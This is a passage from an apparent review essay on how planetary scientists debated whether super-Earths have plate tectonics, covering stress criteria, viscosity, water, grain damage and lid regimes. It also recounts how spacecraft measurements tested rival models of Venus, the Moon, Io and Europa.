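O'Neill and Lenardic's simulations did not assume any exponents, so the exponents don't explain their result in the same way. Stamenković and Breuer attribute the differences among two-dimensional simulations to the choice of yield stress formula, interior temperature and starting conditions. The common element is heat, since modellers' conclusions about plates differed according to how they let interior heat rise with planetary mass.

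### Which stress breaks a lid?

Valencia and colleagues relied on a steady-state balance of forces, in which normal stress exceeds basal shear. Stamenković, Höink and Lenardic doubted that this balance holds while a stagnant lid is breaking, when stresses change quickly. They examined seven three-dimensional simulations of a whole mantle, five of which had an episodic lid.

They tracked both stresses at the base of the lid. Basal shear built up while the lid was stationary, until it failed, and normal stress rose strongly only after the lid had started to move. The lid had also stopped thickening well before it failed, which is evidence against the older idea that a lid sinks once it has grown thick and heavy enough. They then applied each kind of stress to about 20,000 one-dimensional models of how planets first acquire plates. If all the planets started in a similar thermal state, plates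 were more likely on heavier planets under normal stress and less likely under basal shear.

These simulations favour basal shear but don't settle the matter. Convection in them was about a hundred times less vigorous than in the real Earth, by the usual measure. Viscosity varied with temperature by a factor of only 10,000, probably much less than in a real lid. Stamenković, Höink and Lenardic did not measure normal stress in the upper part of the lid, where it should be greatest. They also acknowledge that their data lack the resolution to show whether the rise in normal stress causes sinking or results from it. Stamenković and Seager, writing in the same year, lean towards basal shear but call the question open.

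### 80,000 simulated planets

Stamenković and Seager could not tell which side of the threshold real planets are on, so they ran their model on both sides and looked for conclusions that held either way. In about 80,000 runs, they followed planets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 Earth masses for 13 billion years and varied the other properties over wide ranges.

| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Core's share of the planet's mass | 0 to 65% (Earth: 33%) |
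| Radioactive heating per kilogram | 0.1 to 10 times Earth's |
| Viscosity of the rock at 1,600 K | 0.00001 to 1 billion times Earth's |
| Friction coefficient | 0.1 to 10 times Earth's |
| Starting temperature at the base of the mantle | 3,900 to 20,000 K |

The low starting temperatures are common in the literature, but Stamenković and Seager think they are probably much too low. The high ones describe a planet that formed molten and has just solidified, which they find more plausible.

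They couldn't calculate whether X exceeds 1 on any of these planets, because the constants in the formula are too uncertain, so they divided X for one planet by X for another. If a planet of ten Earth masses has a higher X than an otherwise identical planet of one Earth mass, then greater mass favours plates, even if nobody knows whether either planet has them.

When both planets started hot or both started cool, χ alone determined whether greater mass made plates more or less likely. For every composition and structure, greater mass made them less likely below the critical value of χ and more likely above it. But when one planet could start hot and the other cool, greater mass could have either effect, even for a fixed χ.

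Only three conclusions held on both sides of the threshold:

- If nobody knows a super-Earth's composition, structure and starting temperature, plates could be either more or less likely on it than on Earth.
- Iron in the mantle makes plates less likely on planets of silicate rock that formed molten.
- Planets made largely of carbon compounds are generally poor candidates for plates. No one has confirmed that such planets exist.

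The conclusion about iron holds both below and above the critical χ, but for different reasons. Iron can make rock up to about 1,000 times less viscous. Below the critical χ, the lower viscosity weakens the mantle's drag on the plates. Above it, lower viscosity would normally help, but if the planet starts hot, its mantle cools so effectively that the stresses fall anyway. In carbon planets, the rock is so viscous and conducts heat so well that the upper mantle may hardly convect. Some carbon planets of three to five Earth masses could be exceptions if χ is low.

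Super-Earths may or may not have plate tectonics, which contradicts both of the confident predictions from 2007. Stamenković and Seager found that some other factors matter as much as mass or more. Until someone determines χ, astronomers looking for planets with plates have two conflicting sets of targets. If χ is below the critical value, the best candidate among silicate planets has about Earth's mass, a very large core and a tenth of Earth's radioactive heating. If χ is above it, the best candidates include silicate super-Earths that formed hot.

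All 80,000 runs used the same one-dimensional equations and the same rule for when a plate breaks, so their number is less reassuring than it seems. They covered a very wide range of parameter values but tested structural uncertainty mainly through the choice between the two kinds of stress. Stamenković and Seager also left the effects of water for later work, although van Heck and Tackley had thought water might matter more than size.

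### Rock under extreme pressure

Pressure is the other large gap. Rock deep inside a planet creeps because atoms hop into vacant sites in its crystals, and squeezing the crystals generally makes each hop harder. Viscosity is then roughly proportional to

exp[(E* + PV*) / (R_g·T)]

where P is the pressure and V* is the activation volume, which sets how much pressure slows the hopping. Because V* is in an exponential and P multiplies it, a small error grows enormously with depth. Suppose an estimate of V* is wrong by 0.5 cubic centimetres per mole. At 10 gigapascals (10,000 MPa) and 1,600 K, roughly the conditions in Earth's upper mantle, the viscosity is wrong by 46%. At 1,000 gigapascals and 3,500 K, deep inside a large super-Earth, it is wrong by a factor of about 30 million.

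The pressure at the base of the mantle in a planet of ten Earth masses is about 1,400 gigapascals, ten times the pressure at the base of Earth's. Tackley and colleagues used quantum-mechanical calculations to estimate how magnesium moves through post-perovskite, the mineral they expect to make up most of such a mantle. The resulting viscosity estimate depends on the direction in which the magnesium moves through the crystal. For the easiest direction, viscosity rises by about seven orders of magnitude between 130 and 1,400 gigapascals. For the hardest, it changes little with depth but is above 10^30 pascal-seconds throughout, compared with a reference value of 10^21 for Earth's mantle.

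An earlier estimate by Stamenković and others extrapolated from a mineral found at lower pressures and found that viscosity would rise by about 15 orders of magnitude. The geophysicist Shun-ichiro Karato has argued that viscosity might even fall, because atoms could start to move through the gaps between crystal sites instead of from one vacant site to another. No measurement of the slower movement between vacant sites would reveal that change of mechanism.

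A viscosity of 10^30 pascal-seconds did not stop convection in the deep mantle in Tackley and colleagues' simulations, although it should be high enough to do so. Rock that can't flow can't lose its radioactive heat, so it warms until it is soft enough to move. Whichever direction they assumed for the magnesium, the average viscosity at any depth settled at no more than about 10^26 pascal-seconds. This feedback greatly reduces the effect of the uncertainty on viscosity, but the temperature of the deep mantle remains uncertain.

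In these simulations, the surface plates moved on planets of every size, up to ten Earth masses. Tackley and colleagues had to halve one of the strength parameters to prevent a stagnant lid on the smallest planet, so if anything plates moved more easily on the larger ones. But they didn't design the study to test this systematically. They also ran each simulation until it reached a steady state, which can take billions of years of simulated time. A real planet that began very hot may still be far from that state.

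Noack, Dorn and Baumeister (2024), in *Surfaces and Interiors*, describe how pressure could have the opposite effect. If viscosity rises steeply with depth, only the upper part of the mantle may convect, and this layer may be thinner on heavier planets. The flow would then be slower, the stresses lower and the lid thicker, all of which favour a stagnant lid.

Researchers have found it hard to test these possibilities. Noack and Breuer (2011), in *Propensity of Plate Tectonics on Super-Earths*, report that simulations with realistic values take a lot of computing and often produce numerical errors, so they instead varied properties such as viscosity and mantle thickness around an Earth-like planet. Stamenković and Seager's formulas fail when the deep mantle becomes sluggish, as it might in a massive planet, so their runs can't show what a strong pressure effect would do there. They rank this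 gap as their most serious limitation after the uncertainty about χ.

### From a contradiction to a measurement

In 2007, both teams asked how the ratio of stress to strength changes with a planet's size. Later researchers made progress by asking how it changes with temperature. Any constant multiplier, such as the friction coefficient, cancels out of that comparison, so the remaining dispute is about whether the ratio rises or falls as temperature increases.

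They then found that the sign of the trend depends on χ, reversing at about 0.95. A modeller can therefore tell, before running a model, which conclusion it will reach from its exponents. Takeoff models of AI have a comparable threshold at r = 1.

A threshold also helps to show which measurements would be most useful. Suppose better simulations established that β is 1/4 and γ is 1/2. Basal shear would give a χ of 0.75, and normal stress would give 1.00 if plate length does not depend on the vigour of convection. These values are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the dispute would continue. Finding out which stress breaks a lid would be more useful. If normal stress does, plate length would matter, because any ε above about 0.05 would bring χ below the threshold.

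Stamenković and Seager call for three-dimensional simulations that follow both stresses through time under more realistic conditions, and for experiments that squeeze minerals between diamonds to narrow the estimates of viscosity. They also want to know whether χ changes, for example between a planet that is just forming plates and one that already has them. If it does, each camp could be right about different planets. But even a complete answer would not settle whether an individual planet has plates now, because that can depend on how hot the planet was when it formed, which they do not expect anyone ever to know.

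## Did planetary scientists reach a consensus, and on what?

Planetary scientists have not agreed on whether super-Earths have moving plates, the question from 2007. They share a few conditional answers, which are claims about whether super-Earths have moving plates under particular conditions, and they agree more widely about what is unknown. Part of this progress came from explaining why the 2007 models disagreed, and part from studying mechanisms and types of surface motion that those models had left out.

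### Water and friction

In 2010, the geophysicist Jun Korenaga argued that a planet's size has little effect on whether it has plates, which depends mostly on whether water weakens its faults. *The Conditions for Plate Tectonics on Super-Earths* (Foley, Bercovici and Landuyt, 2011) listed this view, that super-Earths will have plate tectonics if they have liquid water, as a third position alongside the two from 2007.

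Rock near a planet's surface cracks as it cools and shrinks, and water can seep into the cracks. The water's pressure pushes the two sides of a fault apart, offsetting some of the weight that clamps them together. Dry silicate rock has a friction coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8, but a fault full of high-pressure water can slip as easily as if the coefficient were 0.03. If the dry coefficient is 0.7, that requires the water to carry about 96% of the load.

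Korenaga ran more than 300 two-dimensional simulations and derived a rule for how much more viscous a lid can be than the mantle below before it stops moving. The limit rises with the Rayleigh number, so larger planets have an advantage, as Valencia and colleagues argued. But multiplying a planet's mass by ten brings it only about six times closer to the threshold, while raising the friction coefficient from 0.03 to 0.7 takes it many orders of magnitude further away. Even at ten Earth masses, the coefficient generally has to be below about 0.1 for the lid to move. A large, dry planet would therefore keep a stagnant lid, contrary to Valencia and colleagues' boldest claim.

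The groups also disagreed widely about how strong a wet fault is. O'Neill, Jellinek and Lenardic had used a coefficient of 0.15 for planets with surface water, which is above Korenaga's usual limit.

Korenaga doubted that O'Neill and Lenardic's simulations applied to real planets. If the simulated lid had not broken, its viscosity would have varied by a factor of only about 1,000 from top to bottom, compared with nearly 500 million for Earth. Korenaga could not work out why the simulations favoured smaller planets, because their published description was incomplete.

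Korenaga assumes that the lid breaks by brittle failure and that only water can weaken it enough for the break to start. Frictional heating, for example, can also weaken a fault, but only once the fault is slipping. A mechanism that didn't depend on brittle failure could lead to a different conclusion.

### Damage and healing

Foley, Bercovici and Landuyt studied such a mechanism, called grain damage. When rock deforms, a small fraction of the energy goes into making its crystal grains smaller. Rock with fine enough grains flows more easily, so the weakened zone deforms faster and its grains can shrink further. *Grain-damage hysteresis and plate tectonic states* (Bercovici and Ricard, 2016) cites mylonites, fine-grained rocks that form where the lithosphere has deformed intensely, as evidence that this happens on Earth.

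The grains also grow back, which heals the rock. They grow faster at high temperatures, so a damaged zone lasts longer in a cold lid than in a hot one. In the yield-stress models that both 2007 teams and Korenaga used, rock regains its full strength as soon as it stops deforming. With grain damage, an inactive plate boundary can stay weak for a long time and later become active again.

The full paper, *The conditions for plate tectonics on super-Earths* (2012), proposes that plates form when damage lowers the viscosity of narrow zones in the lid to that of the mantle below. Simulations of convection supported this rule. Under this rule, plates are more likely on larger planets, where more vigorous convection can overcome a greater initial difference in viscosity, and on planets with cooler surfaces, where damage heals more slowly.

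Both theories can explain why Venus has no plates. In Korenaga's theory, the cause is the lack of surface water. In the damage theory, it is the heat, with an average surface temperature of 464 °C according to Byrne and colleagues. The best test would be a large, cool, dry planet, where the damage theory allows plates but Korenaga's rules them out. The Solar System has no such planet. Mars is cool and dry but has only 11% of Earth's mass.

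### One set of conditions, two outcomes

Korenaga looked for the conditions that produce plates, as did Foley's team. According to Bercovici and Ricard, the geophysicist Norman Sleep suggested in 2000 that the same conditions might allow either a moving lid or a stagnant lid. Lenardic and Crowley developed this idea in 2012, arguing that two planets could have the same interior and surface temperatures but different kinds of lid.

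This is called hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. For example, it takes more force to start a heavy crate sliding than to keep it sliding. If the force is between those two values, a moving crate keeps moving and a stationary one stays still, so measuring only the force would not reveal whether the crate was moving.

A planet's lid may behave in a similar way. Sinking plates cool the mantle and make it more viscous, which can increase the stress it exerts on the plates and keep them moving. A stagnant lid keeps heat in, so the mantle stays hot and flows easily beneath the lid without breaking it. This explanation works only if a hotter mantle exerts less stress, which requires χ, the exponent that determines whether heat helps or hinders plates, to be below its critical value. Another explanation is grain damage. Bercovici and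 Ricard calculated that under the same stress, rock can be either coarse-grained and strong or fine-grained and weak. They place Earth in the range where both states are possible, and Venus at the edge, where only the strong state remains.

*Hysteresis in mantle convection* (2012) reports simulations in which models with the same lid strength and equally vigorous convection had different kinds of lid, depending on their history. The range of conditions that allowed more than one outcome widened as viscosity became more sensitive to temperature. Many simulations make viscosity much less sensitive to temperature than it is in real rock, so if the trend continues, history may matter more on real planets than in those simulations.

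*The effects of internal heating and large scale climate variations* (Weller, Lenardic and O'Neill, 2015) later used three-dimensional simulations to link this range to a planet's age. The simulations represented age by internal heating, because radioactive heating declines over time. When the lid was moderately to very strong, it was stagnant at both high and low heating, and several stable states were possible in between. O'Neill and Lenardic, one of the two teams from 2007, had thus co-written a paper in which the same settings could lead to more than one result.

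Because of hysteresis, two teams could also give a model planet the same final properties, reach opposite conclusions and both be right about their own simulations. Measuring the planet's present state more accurately would not resolve the disagreement.

### The end of the "plate tectonics wars"

A 2013 magazine article called the dispute the "plate tectonics wars". Stamenković, Breuer and Seager said in a 2014 conference abstract that their approach resolved the earlier disagreements, and Stamenković and Seager declared the wars over in a section heading of their 2016 paper. They had good grounds for this, because they could reproduce the main trends from other groups' simulations with one simple model, and they had traced the contradictions to the value of χ and to how interior heat increased with a planet's mass.

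In the next section of the paper, Stamenković and Seager write that it "remains an open question" whether χ is above or below its critical value in real planets. They had explained why the models disagreed but had not determined whether large planets have plate tectonics.

The explanation was also less complete than the heading implies. Stamenković and Seager say their model can explain the trends in the grain-damage simulations, among others, but they left the effects of water and surface temperature for later work. Water is the main factor in Korenaga's theory, and surface temperature is an important one in the damage theory. Stamenković and Seager's one-dimensional model also can't represent a lid that is weak in one region and strong in another.

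Planetary scientists have continued to disagree about how a planet's mass affects plate tectonics. Noack and colleagues conclude in their 2024 review that greater mass could make plate tectonics more or less likely, depending on a planet's heat sources and on how pressure affects viscosity. In *Exploring Tectonic Behaviour in Sub- and Super-Earths* (2025), Zaharia, Ballmer and colleagues describe earlier findings on mass and tectonics as "often inconsistent".

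### More than two kinds of lid

Valencia and colleagues asked whether super-Earths have plate tectonics, a yes-or-no question. O'Neill and Lenardic also considered an episodic lid. In *Dissecting the puzzle of tectonic lid regimes in terrestrial planets* (2025), Lyu, Ballmer and colleagues identified six kinds of lid, including one nobody had described before.

| Regime | What the lid does |
|---|---|
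| Mobile | Plates move continuously and sink under their own weight |
| Stagnant | A single thick shell barely moves |
| Episodic | Long stagnant periods alternate with periods of rapid overturn |
| Sluggish | The mantle slowly drags the plates along |
| Plutonic-squishy | Magma that solidifies underground softens parts of the lid, which deform and drip into the mantle |
| Episodic-squishy (new) | Plutonic-squishy behaviour alternates with mobile plates |

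Lyu and colleagues simulated 10 billion years of convection in half of a two-dimensional slice through an Earth-like planet, until its average properties stopped drifting. They classified each run mainly by its mobility and plateness. Mobility is the speed of the surface divided by the speed of the mantle, and is above 1 for a mobile lid. Plateness is close to 1 when nearly all the deformation happens along narrow boundaries, as on Earth. They warn that the dividing lines between regimes would shift in a different model, and they had to inspect some runs by eye to tell an episodic lid from an episodic-squishy one.

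They then varied the interior heat and the yield stress at the surface. Below about 90 MPa, the lid was mobile at every level of heat they tried. For stronger lids, the outcome depended on heat:

- **Hot planets** had an episodic lid between about 130 and 180 MPa, and a stagnant lid above that.
- **Moderately warm planets** had an episodic-squishy lid from about 120 MPa, and a plutonic-squishy lid at higher strengths.
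- **Cool planets** had a sluggish lid above about 120 MPa.

In these results, a planet with a strong lid goes from stagnant to plutonic-squishy to sluggish as it cools. The surface moves more at each stage, but it never has plates that sink under their own weight, as Earth's do. So cooling favours plate tectonics if the term covers any surface motion, but makes no difference if the term requires a mobile lid.

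The simulations also weaken the case for hysteresis. Lyu and colleagues changed the yield stress partway through some runs to see whether the old regime would persist. When they lowered it, the lid changed almost at once to the regime expected for its new strength. The change sometimes took up to 1.5 billion years when they raised it, but they judged that history had a limited effect. They think that melting and the formation of new crust probably keep the system from getting stuck. *Hysteresis in mantle convection* found more than one lasting outcome, so model results still differ on how much a planet's past matters. *Rocky Planets as Heat Engines*, a recent review, accepts that identical properties can lead to different tectonic states.

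### Where the magma goes

Zaharia and colleagues used the same simulation program as Lyu and colleagues but varied planetary mass, from 0.5 to 2 Earth masses. When the yield stress was low, mass had only a weak effect on whether the lid was mobile.

At higher yield stresses, Zaharia and colleagues found a stagnant lid when most of the magma erupted and a plutonic-squishy lid when most of it solidified underground. Lava cools quickly on the surface and builds a thick, cold lid, while magma that stays underground heats the lid from inside and softens it. On Earth, about four to nine times as much magma solidifies underground as erupts. Zaharia and colleagues also found the new episodic-squishy regime between low and high yield stresses.

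They point out that many earlier studies had left out melting and the formation of crust. Stamenković and Seager did test the effect of melting and found that it did not change their conclusions qualitatively. The two findings are compatible, since a model whose only spatial dimension is depth can account for the heat that magma carries but not for the weak patches that magma leaves in a lid.

Zaharia and colleagues' evidence is limited. They presented it in a conference abstract, which gives no figures for how weak the effect of mass was. Their largest planet had twice Earth's mass, whereas the debate that began in 2007 concerned planets of up to ten Earth masses. Concluding that mass matters little at that size would mean extrapolating by a factor of five, into a range where pressure could greatly change the deep mantle's viscosity.

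### What the field agreed on

The main proposals since 2010 differ both on what decides whether a planet has plates and on the role of mass.

| Proposal | What mainly decides | Effect of greater mass |
|---|---|---|
| Korenaga | Whether water weakens faults | Slightly favours plates |
| Foley and colleagues | Whether damage outpaces healing | Favours plates, as does a cool surface |
| Lenardic and Crowley | The planet's history | Not enough to predict the outcome |
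| Stamenković and Seager | χ and the starting temperature | Either direction, depending on χ |
| Zaharia and colleagues | Strength of the lid and where magma solidifies | Weak, up to two Earth masses |

The table shows no agreement on whether super-Earths have plates. Byrne and colleagues review two decades of theory about the interiors and tectonics of super-Earths and describe that body of work as "sizeable—if not unanimous".

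The best-supported conditional answer is that plates move if the lid is weak enough. Korenaga found this by varying friction, and both Lyu and colleagues and Zaharia and colleagues found it by varying the yield stress. But all of these studies rely on the assumption that a lid gives way at a yield stress, so it is unsurprising that yield stress mattered. The damage theory does not rely on that assumption and gives size a larger role.

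Stamenković and Seager gave a more specific answer, that the effect of mass depends on χ, but the field has not adopted this as a common framework. Lyu et al. and Zaharia et al. instead organized their results by yield stress, heat and magma.

Researchers reached these conditional answers by reproducing rival results and adding new mechanisms. They found that the contradiction came largely from assumptions about heat and stress, but nobody fully explained O'Neill and Lenardic's original result. Van Heck and Tackley could only suggest an error in converting units, and Korenaga lacked a full description of the model. A shared benchmark, in which every group models the same fully specified planet, is designed to expose such problems. Stamenković and Seager instead based their resolution on comparing trends across models that differed in many ways at once. This method can identify a likely cause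 of the contradiction but can't rule out a mistake in a particular program.

New mechanisms had the opposite effect from reproduction. Each explained some of what the earlier models had missed but also added a quantity that nobody can measure on a distant planet, such as the water in its faults or the share of its magma that erupts.

Researchers agree most broadly on what is unknown. Several groups accept that they don't know how viscous rock is deep inside a super-Earth or what first weakens a planet's lid. The second is unknown even for Earth. Lyu and colleagues infer from the geological record that Earth's lid has become weaker as the planet cooled. They list grain damage, changes in friction and wet sediments among the possible reasons, but say their comparison provides no direct evidence for any of them.

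Researchers also recognize that "super-Earth" may not describe a single kind of planet, so there may be no single answer for all of them. Byrne and colleagues note that some may be the cores of larger planets that lost thick hydrogen atmospheres, which could have kept their interiors warm for billions of years. Others, such as LHS 3844 b, are almost certainly bare rock. *Super-Earths and Earth-like Exoplanets* (2024) adds that planets close to their stars may have different tectonics because one side always faces the star.

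Even much better data might not settle the question for an individual planet. Spacecraft have mapped Venus and landed on it, but Lyu and colleagues report that its present tectonic regime is still controversial. They think it could be episodic-squishy, or a mixture of squishy and sluggish.

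## How did rival models fare when measurements arrived?

A spacecraft helped scientists settle an earlier dispute about Venus, though they still disagree about its tectonics. Around 1960 they had three explanations for the planet's strong microwave emission, and in 1962 NASA's Mariner 2 carried an instrument designed to test one against the others. Measurements later changed similar disputes about dust on the Moon, heat inside Jupiter's moon Io, and the ice on Jupiter's moon Europa. The first evidence about a super-Earth's surface that bears on plate tectonics came in 2026.

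### Three explanations for a hot Venus

Astronomers can estimate a planet's temperature by using a radiometer to measure the strength of the radiation it emits. Bailey (2013), in *Mariner 2 and its Legacy*, recounts that infrared observations in 1924 gave Venus a temperature of about 230–240 K, well below freezing (273 K). That infrared radiation comes from the cloud tops, about 70 kilometres up, but microwaves can pass through the clouds. In 1956 Cornell Mayer, at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, measured the planet's microwave emission at a wavelength of 3.15 centimetres and found a temperature of 560–620 K, around the melting point of lead (about 600 K).

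These figures are brightness temperatures, the temperatures at which a perfect emitter would give off the same radiation. Other observers soon got similar values at wavelengths up to 10 centimetres, but only about 410 K at 0.86 centimetres.

One explanation was a greenhouse effect, in which sunlight warms the surface and the atmosphere traps the heat. Rupert Wildt had estimated in 1940 that carbon dioxide could warm Venus to roughly 400 K (American Institute of Physics, *Venus & Mars*, 2025). Reaching the 600 K derived from radio observations seemed impossible. In *The Radiation Balance of Venus*, Sagan (1960) started from that temperature and calculated what kind of atmosphere would produce it.

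Without an atmosphere, a quickly rotating Venus would be at about 250 K. Emission grows as the fourth power of temperature, so a surface at 600 K gives off about 33 times as much heat as one at 250 K. Sagan calculated that the atmosphere would have to absorb about 99.5% of the heat from the hotter surface. Carbon dioxide lets some infrared wavelengths through, and Sagan proposed that water vapour blocked them. His model had a surface pressure of about 4 atmospheres, clouds of ice crystals, and enough water vapour to make a layer of liquid 10 centimetres deep.

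The second explanation allowed the surface to be cool. In 1961, D. E. Jones of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) proposed that the microwaves came from free electrons in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. A layer of electrons at 600 K would be opaque at wavelengths above 5 centimetres and transparent below 1 centimetre, so radiation from the cooler planet beneath could explain the low reading at 0.86 centimetres. However, Walker and Sagan (1966), in *The Ionospheric Model of the Venus Microwave Emission*, estimated that the model required 1 to 10 billion electrons per cubic centimetre. In 1960, Sagan had called densities a thousand times those in Earth's ionosphere implausible, but he co-wrote a paper developing the ionospheric model in 1961.

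The third was Ernst Öpik's "aeolosphere", in which winds drive thick dust across the planet and friction heats the surface.

All three models matched a brightness temperature of 600 K because their creators had designed them to. Measuring that temperature more precisely would not have helped anyone choose between them.

### Looking for changes over time

The models differed on how much the emission should vary. In the ionospheric model, particles from the Sun maintained the electrons, so the emission could change within minutes. The greenhouse model allowed slower changes between day and night, while the dust model allowed hardly any.

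Drake (1962), in *10 CM Observations of Venus in 1961*, used this difference to test the models with a radio telescope on 68 days. The emission varied by no more than about 2% from day to day, and its strength changed with wavelength in a way very close to that of a solid surface. Both results counted against the ionosphere. But two Soviet astronomers, Kuzmin and Salomonovich, had observed Venus at nearly the same wavelength over the same months and reported swings between 450 and 1,000 K, which would have favored the ionosphere.

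Drake also found that the average temperature varied by about 78 K as different parts of the planet came into view. The dust model did not allow so large a variation, so Drake rejected it and concluded that only the greenhouse model fitted the data. Later measurements showed that Venus's surface is at almost the same temperature by day and by night. Drake was right to reject the dust model, but he did so because of a variation that was not a real difference in surface temperature.

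### Brighter or darker at the edge?

Mariner 2 tested a different prediction, about whether the edge of Venus's disk, or limb, would be brighter or darker in microwaves than the centre. A spacecraft looks through more atmosphere at the limb because its line of sight passes through at a slant. If the microwaves came from a hot ionosphere, the limb would be brighter because the longer path would contain more electrons, whereas if they came from a hot surface, the limb would be darker because the longer path would absorb more of them.

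A simplified formula for the brightness temperature, which ignores reflection from the surface, is

T = T_s·e^(−τm) + T_a·(1 − e^(−τm))

T_s is the surface temperature, T_a is the temperature of the layer above it, and τ is the layer's optical depth, a measure of how opaque the layer is when viewed from directly above. The path through the layer is m times as long as the vertical path.

Walker and Sagan give the ionosphere an optical depth of about 2 at 3 centimetres. The depth grows as the square of the wavelength, so it is 0.8 at 19 millimetres, the wavelength Mariner 2 used for this test. The table assumes a 600 K ionosphere above a 300 K surface in one case, and 250 K clouds with an optical depth of 0.2 above a 700 K surface in the other.

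| Path through the layer | Hot ionosphere, cool surface | Cool clouds, hot surface |
|---|---|---|
| Straight down | 470 K | 620 K |
| Twice as long | 540 K | 550 K |
| Four times as long | 590 K | 450 K |

A scan across Venus's disk could distinguish the two models, because the temperature rises towards the edge in one and falls in the other. A single reading partway to the edge, where the path through the atmosphere is twice as long, could hardly do so. Radio telescopes on Earth couldn't resolve enough detail for a scan, so the test needed a spacecraft. Mariner 2's microwave radiometer weighed 9.9 kilograms, more than its other five scientific instruments combined.

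A leading supporter of each model helped run the mission's measurements of Venus's temperature. Jones was one of the four investigators for the microwave radiometer, and Sagan was on the team for a smaller infrared radiometer.

Mariner 2 passed within about 35,000 kilometres of Venus on 14 December 1962 and scanned the disk three times. Each antenna's beam was about a sixth as wide as the disk, according to *Mariner 2 microwave radiometer experiment and results* (1964). The scan along the boundary between day and night, near the middle of the disk, peaked at about 570 K, compared with about 460 K on the dark side and 400 K on the sunlit side. The disk was dimmer toward its edge, as expected if the surface was hot.

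This counted strongly against the ionospheric model but did not distinguish between the other two, since the surface was hot in both. Stronger evidence against Öpik's explanation came in 1972, when the Soviet lander Venera 8 detected some sunlight at the ground, as a greenhouse effect requires.

### How supporters tried to save the cool surface

Some researchers continued to defend a cool surface after the flyby. In 1964, A. D. Danilov proposed an ionosphere with holes in it, which would make most of the disk darken towards the edge and leave only a thin bright rim. Walker and Sagan replied that Mariner 2's scans were sharp enough to rule out most plausible rims of this kind, but they conceded that with "sufficient ingenuity" someone could place the holes to imitate the observed darkening.

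They therefore examined the very high electron density that every ionospheric model needed. They calculated how quickly sunlight and solar particles could free electrons on Venus and how quickly those electrons would recombine with ions. Even under favourable assumptions, the calculated density was too low.

Other researchers suggested that the microwaves came from tiny electrical discharges between cloud droplets. Pollack and Sagan (1967) checked this against Mariner 2's scans in *A Critical Test of the Electrical Discharge Model*. They varied the surface temperature, the opacity of the clouds and the strength of the discharges, and allowed some of these to differ across the planet. No plausible version with a surface at 450 K or below matched the scans. Pollack and Sagan thought some people were reluctant to accept a hot surface partly because it made life on Venus very hard to imagine.

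### What the greenhouse model got wrong

Mariner 2 showed that Venus's surface was hot but revealed much less about its atmosphere. Kaplan (1964), in *Venus, Recent Physical Data for*, inferred a surface pressure of 10 ± 3 bars (one bar is about Earth's air pressure at sea level) from the widths of lines in the planet's spectrum. Kaplan also assumed the atmosphere was 10% carbon dioxide when estimating Venus's radius, and suggested that the clouds were mostly organic compounds. Brooks (1967), in *Comprehensive Summary of Available Knowledge of the Meteorology of Mars and Venus*, thought the greenhouse model best explained the planet's microwaves. But Brooks thought the atmosphere was mostly nitrogen and neon, with little carbon dioxide and a pressure of around 50 atmospheres.

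Brooks's survey appeared in May 1967. On 18 October, the Soviet probe Venera 4 parachuted into Venus's atmosphere and found that it was mostly carbon dioxide. The probe's last readings were about 535 K and 18 atmospheres, which Soviet scientists at first took for conditions on the ground. The American spacecraft Mariner 5 flew past a day later. As the spacecraft went behind the planet, the atmosphere bent its radio signals, and scientists used the bending to calculate the air's density at different distances from the planet's centre. They combined this with radar measurements of Venus's radius and established that Venera 4 had stopped transmitting about 25 kilometres above the ground.

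| | Sagan's model (1960) | Venus |
|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | 600 K (taken from observations) | About 750 K |
| Surface pressure | About 4 atmospheres | About 92 bars |
| Main reason for the extra warming | Water vapour | Very dense carbon dioxide |
| Clouds | Ice crystals | Sulphuric acid |

Sagan was right that the microwaves came from the surface and that a greenhouse effect heated it, but wrong about most of the atmosphere. His model had far too little carbon dioxide and far too much water vapour, and these errors partly cancelled. It also didn't predict the temperature, which was one of its inputs. In this case, confirming where the microwaves came from was not good evidence for the model's other claims.

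### How deep is the dust on the Moon?

In the 1950s, scientists disagreed about what filled the large basins that form the Moon's dark plains. Many thought it was lava, but in 1955 the astrophysicist Thomas Gold argued that it was fine dust worn from the surrounding highlands, perhaps more than a kilometre deep. Some people feared that a spacecraft would sink into the dust.

The Soviet lander Luna 9, which weighed about 100 kilograms, touched down on 3 February 1966 and sent back pictures. Surveyor 1, an American lander of nearly 300 kilograms, followed on 2 June, and its feet sank only a few centimetres. The landings showed that the ground could support a spacecraft, but not how deep the dust was, since deep, packed powder could also have held the landers up. Apollo astronauts later brought back basalt, a dark volcanic rock, from the plains, where the lava is covered by a layer of powder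 and broken rock that is typically a few metres deep. Gold was right that the surface is powdery, but he overestimated the depth by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Volcanoes on Io

Io's radius is only about 5% larger than the Moon's, and its density is similar. A scientist extrapolating from size alone would have expected another cold, cratered world, because a small body loses the heat from its formation and from radioactive decay relatively quickly.

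Stanton Peale, Patrick Cassen and Ray Reynolds considered a different source of heat. The gravity of two neighbouring moons keeps Io's orbit slightly elliptical, so its distance from Jupiter changes during every orbit of 42 hours. Jupiter's pull stretches Io by a varying amount, and friction inside the rock turns some of that motion into heat. The power is

P = (21/2)·(k₂/Q)·n⁵R⁵e²/G

Here R is Io's radius, n is how fast it orbits in radians per second, e is the eccentricity of the orbit, and G is the gravitational constant. The Love number, k₂, describes how easily Io deforms, and a lower Q means more of the energy becomes heat. If Io were solid rock of ordinary stiffness, k₂ would be about 0.03. With that value, a typical Q of 100 and an eccentricity of 0.004, the power is between one and two trillion watts. Peale and colleagues argued that this heating would melt the interior, and that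 the remaining shell would flex more easily and produce still more heat.

Their paper appeared on 2 March 1979, three days before Voyager 1's closest approach to Io. They proposed that the spacecraft's pictures might show signs of a largely molten interior. On 9 March, Linda Morabito, an engineer at JPL, noticed a volcanic plume nearly 300 kilometres high in a picture Voyager 1 had taken the day before.

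Later measurements put Io's total heat output at about 100 trillion watts, far above the figure for a solid moon. But in 2024, scientists who analysed Io's gravity reported that Io has no shallow global magma ocean. Peale and colleagues were right about the source of the heat and right to expect it to be intense, but the interior is apparently more solid than they thought.

### Thick or thin ice on Europa

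Europa has a saltwater ocean under a shell of ice. Model estimates of the shell's thickness ranged from less than a kilometre to tens of kilometres. The thickness matters for the possibility of life because oxygen and nutrients from the surface would have to travel further through a thick shell to reach the ocean.

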